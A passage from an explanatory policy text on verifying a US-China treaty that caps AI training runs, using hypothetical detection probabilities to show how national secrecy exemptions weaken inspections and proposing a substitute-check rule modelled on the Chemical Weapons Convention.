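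To illustrate the danger with hypothetical numbers, suppose that re-running samples has a 60% chance of catching a hidden training run, the inspectors' own sensors also have a 60% chance, and ordinary visits have a 20% chance. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example on certification, a senator who initially thinks there is a 20% chance of cheating.

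| Exemptions in force | Chance of catching a hidden run | Chance that China complies if nobody finds one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 97% |
| American or Chinese rule alone | 68% | 93% |
| Both rules | 20% | 83% |

The first exemption lowers the chance of detection by 19 percentage points, and the second lowers it by another 48. The detection methods back each other up, so losing one is tolerable as long as another remains. A government that would cheat only if it had a better than even chance of escaping detection would still be deterred under either exemption alone, but not under both, so each legislature could honestly say that its own exemption had done little harm.

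Exemptions for particular places add up in the same way. If each country could keep 5% of a stock of a million H100s out of inspectors' sight, those 50,000 chips could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling in about 11 hours. A second exemption, say for state-owned companies, would create another place to cheat. The same exemptions would do less damage to a testing treaty because its checks need less access.

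The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies China's major treaties, could wait for the Senate to act first, as Russia's Duma did. It would then know every American exemption and could add its own. If the combined exemptions left too little to verify, the president would have to ask the Senate for another two-thirds vote. To avoid this, the two governments could exchange complete lists of the exemptions they want and write the agreed ones into the treaty before either legislature votes.

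The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a useful rule for whatever remains. A country that limits access during a challenge inspection must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors' concern in some other way. A firmer version for AI might read:

> A party that uses a secrecy exemption to refuse an agreed check shall offer another check that gives inspectors equivalent evidence.

The owner of an American data centre could then keep Chinese devices out, for example, by moving the chips into small groups with slow connections that inspectors could examine by eye. Senators would have to accept that each refused check would require a substitute, which some companies would find more expensive.
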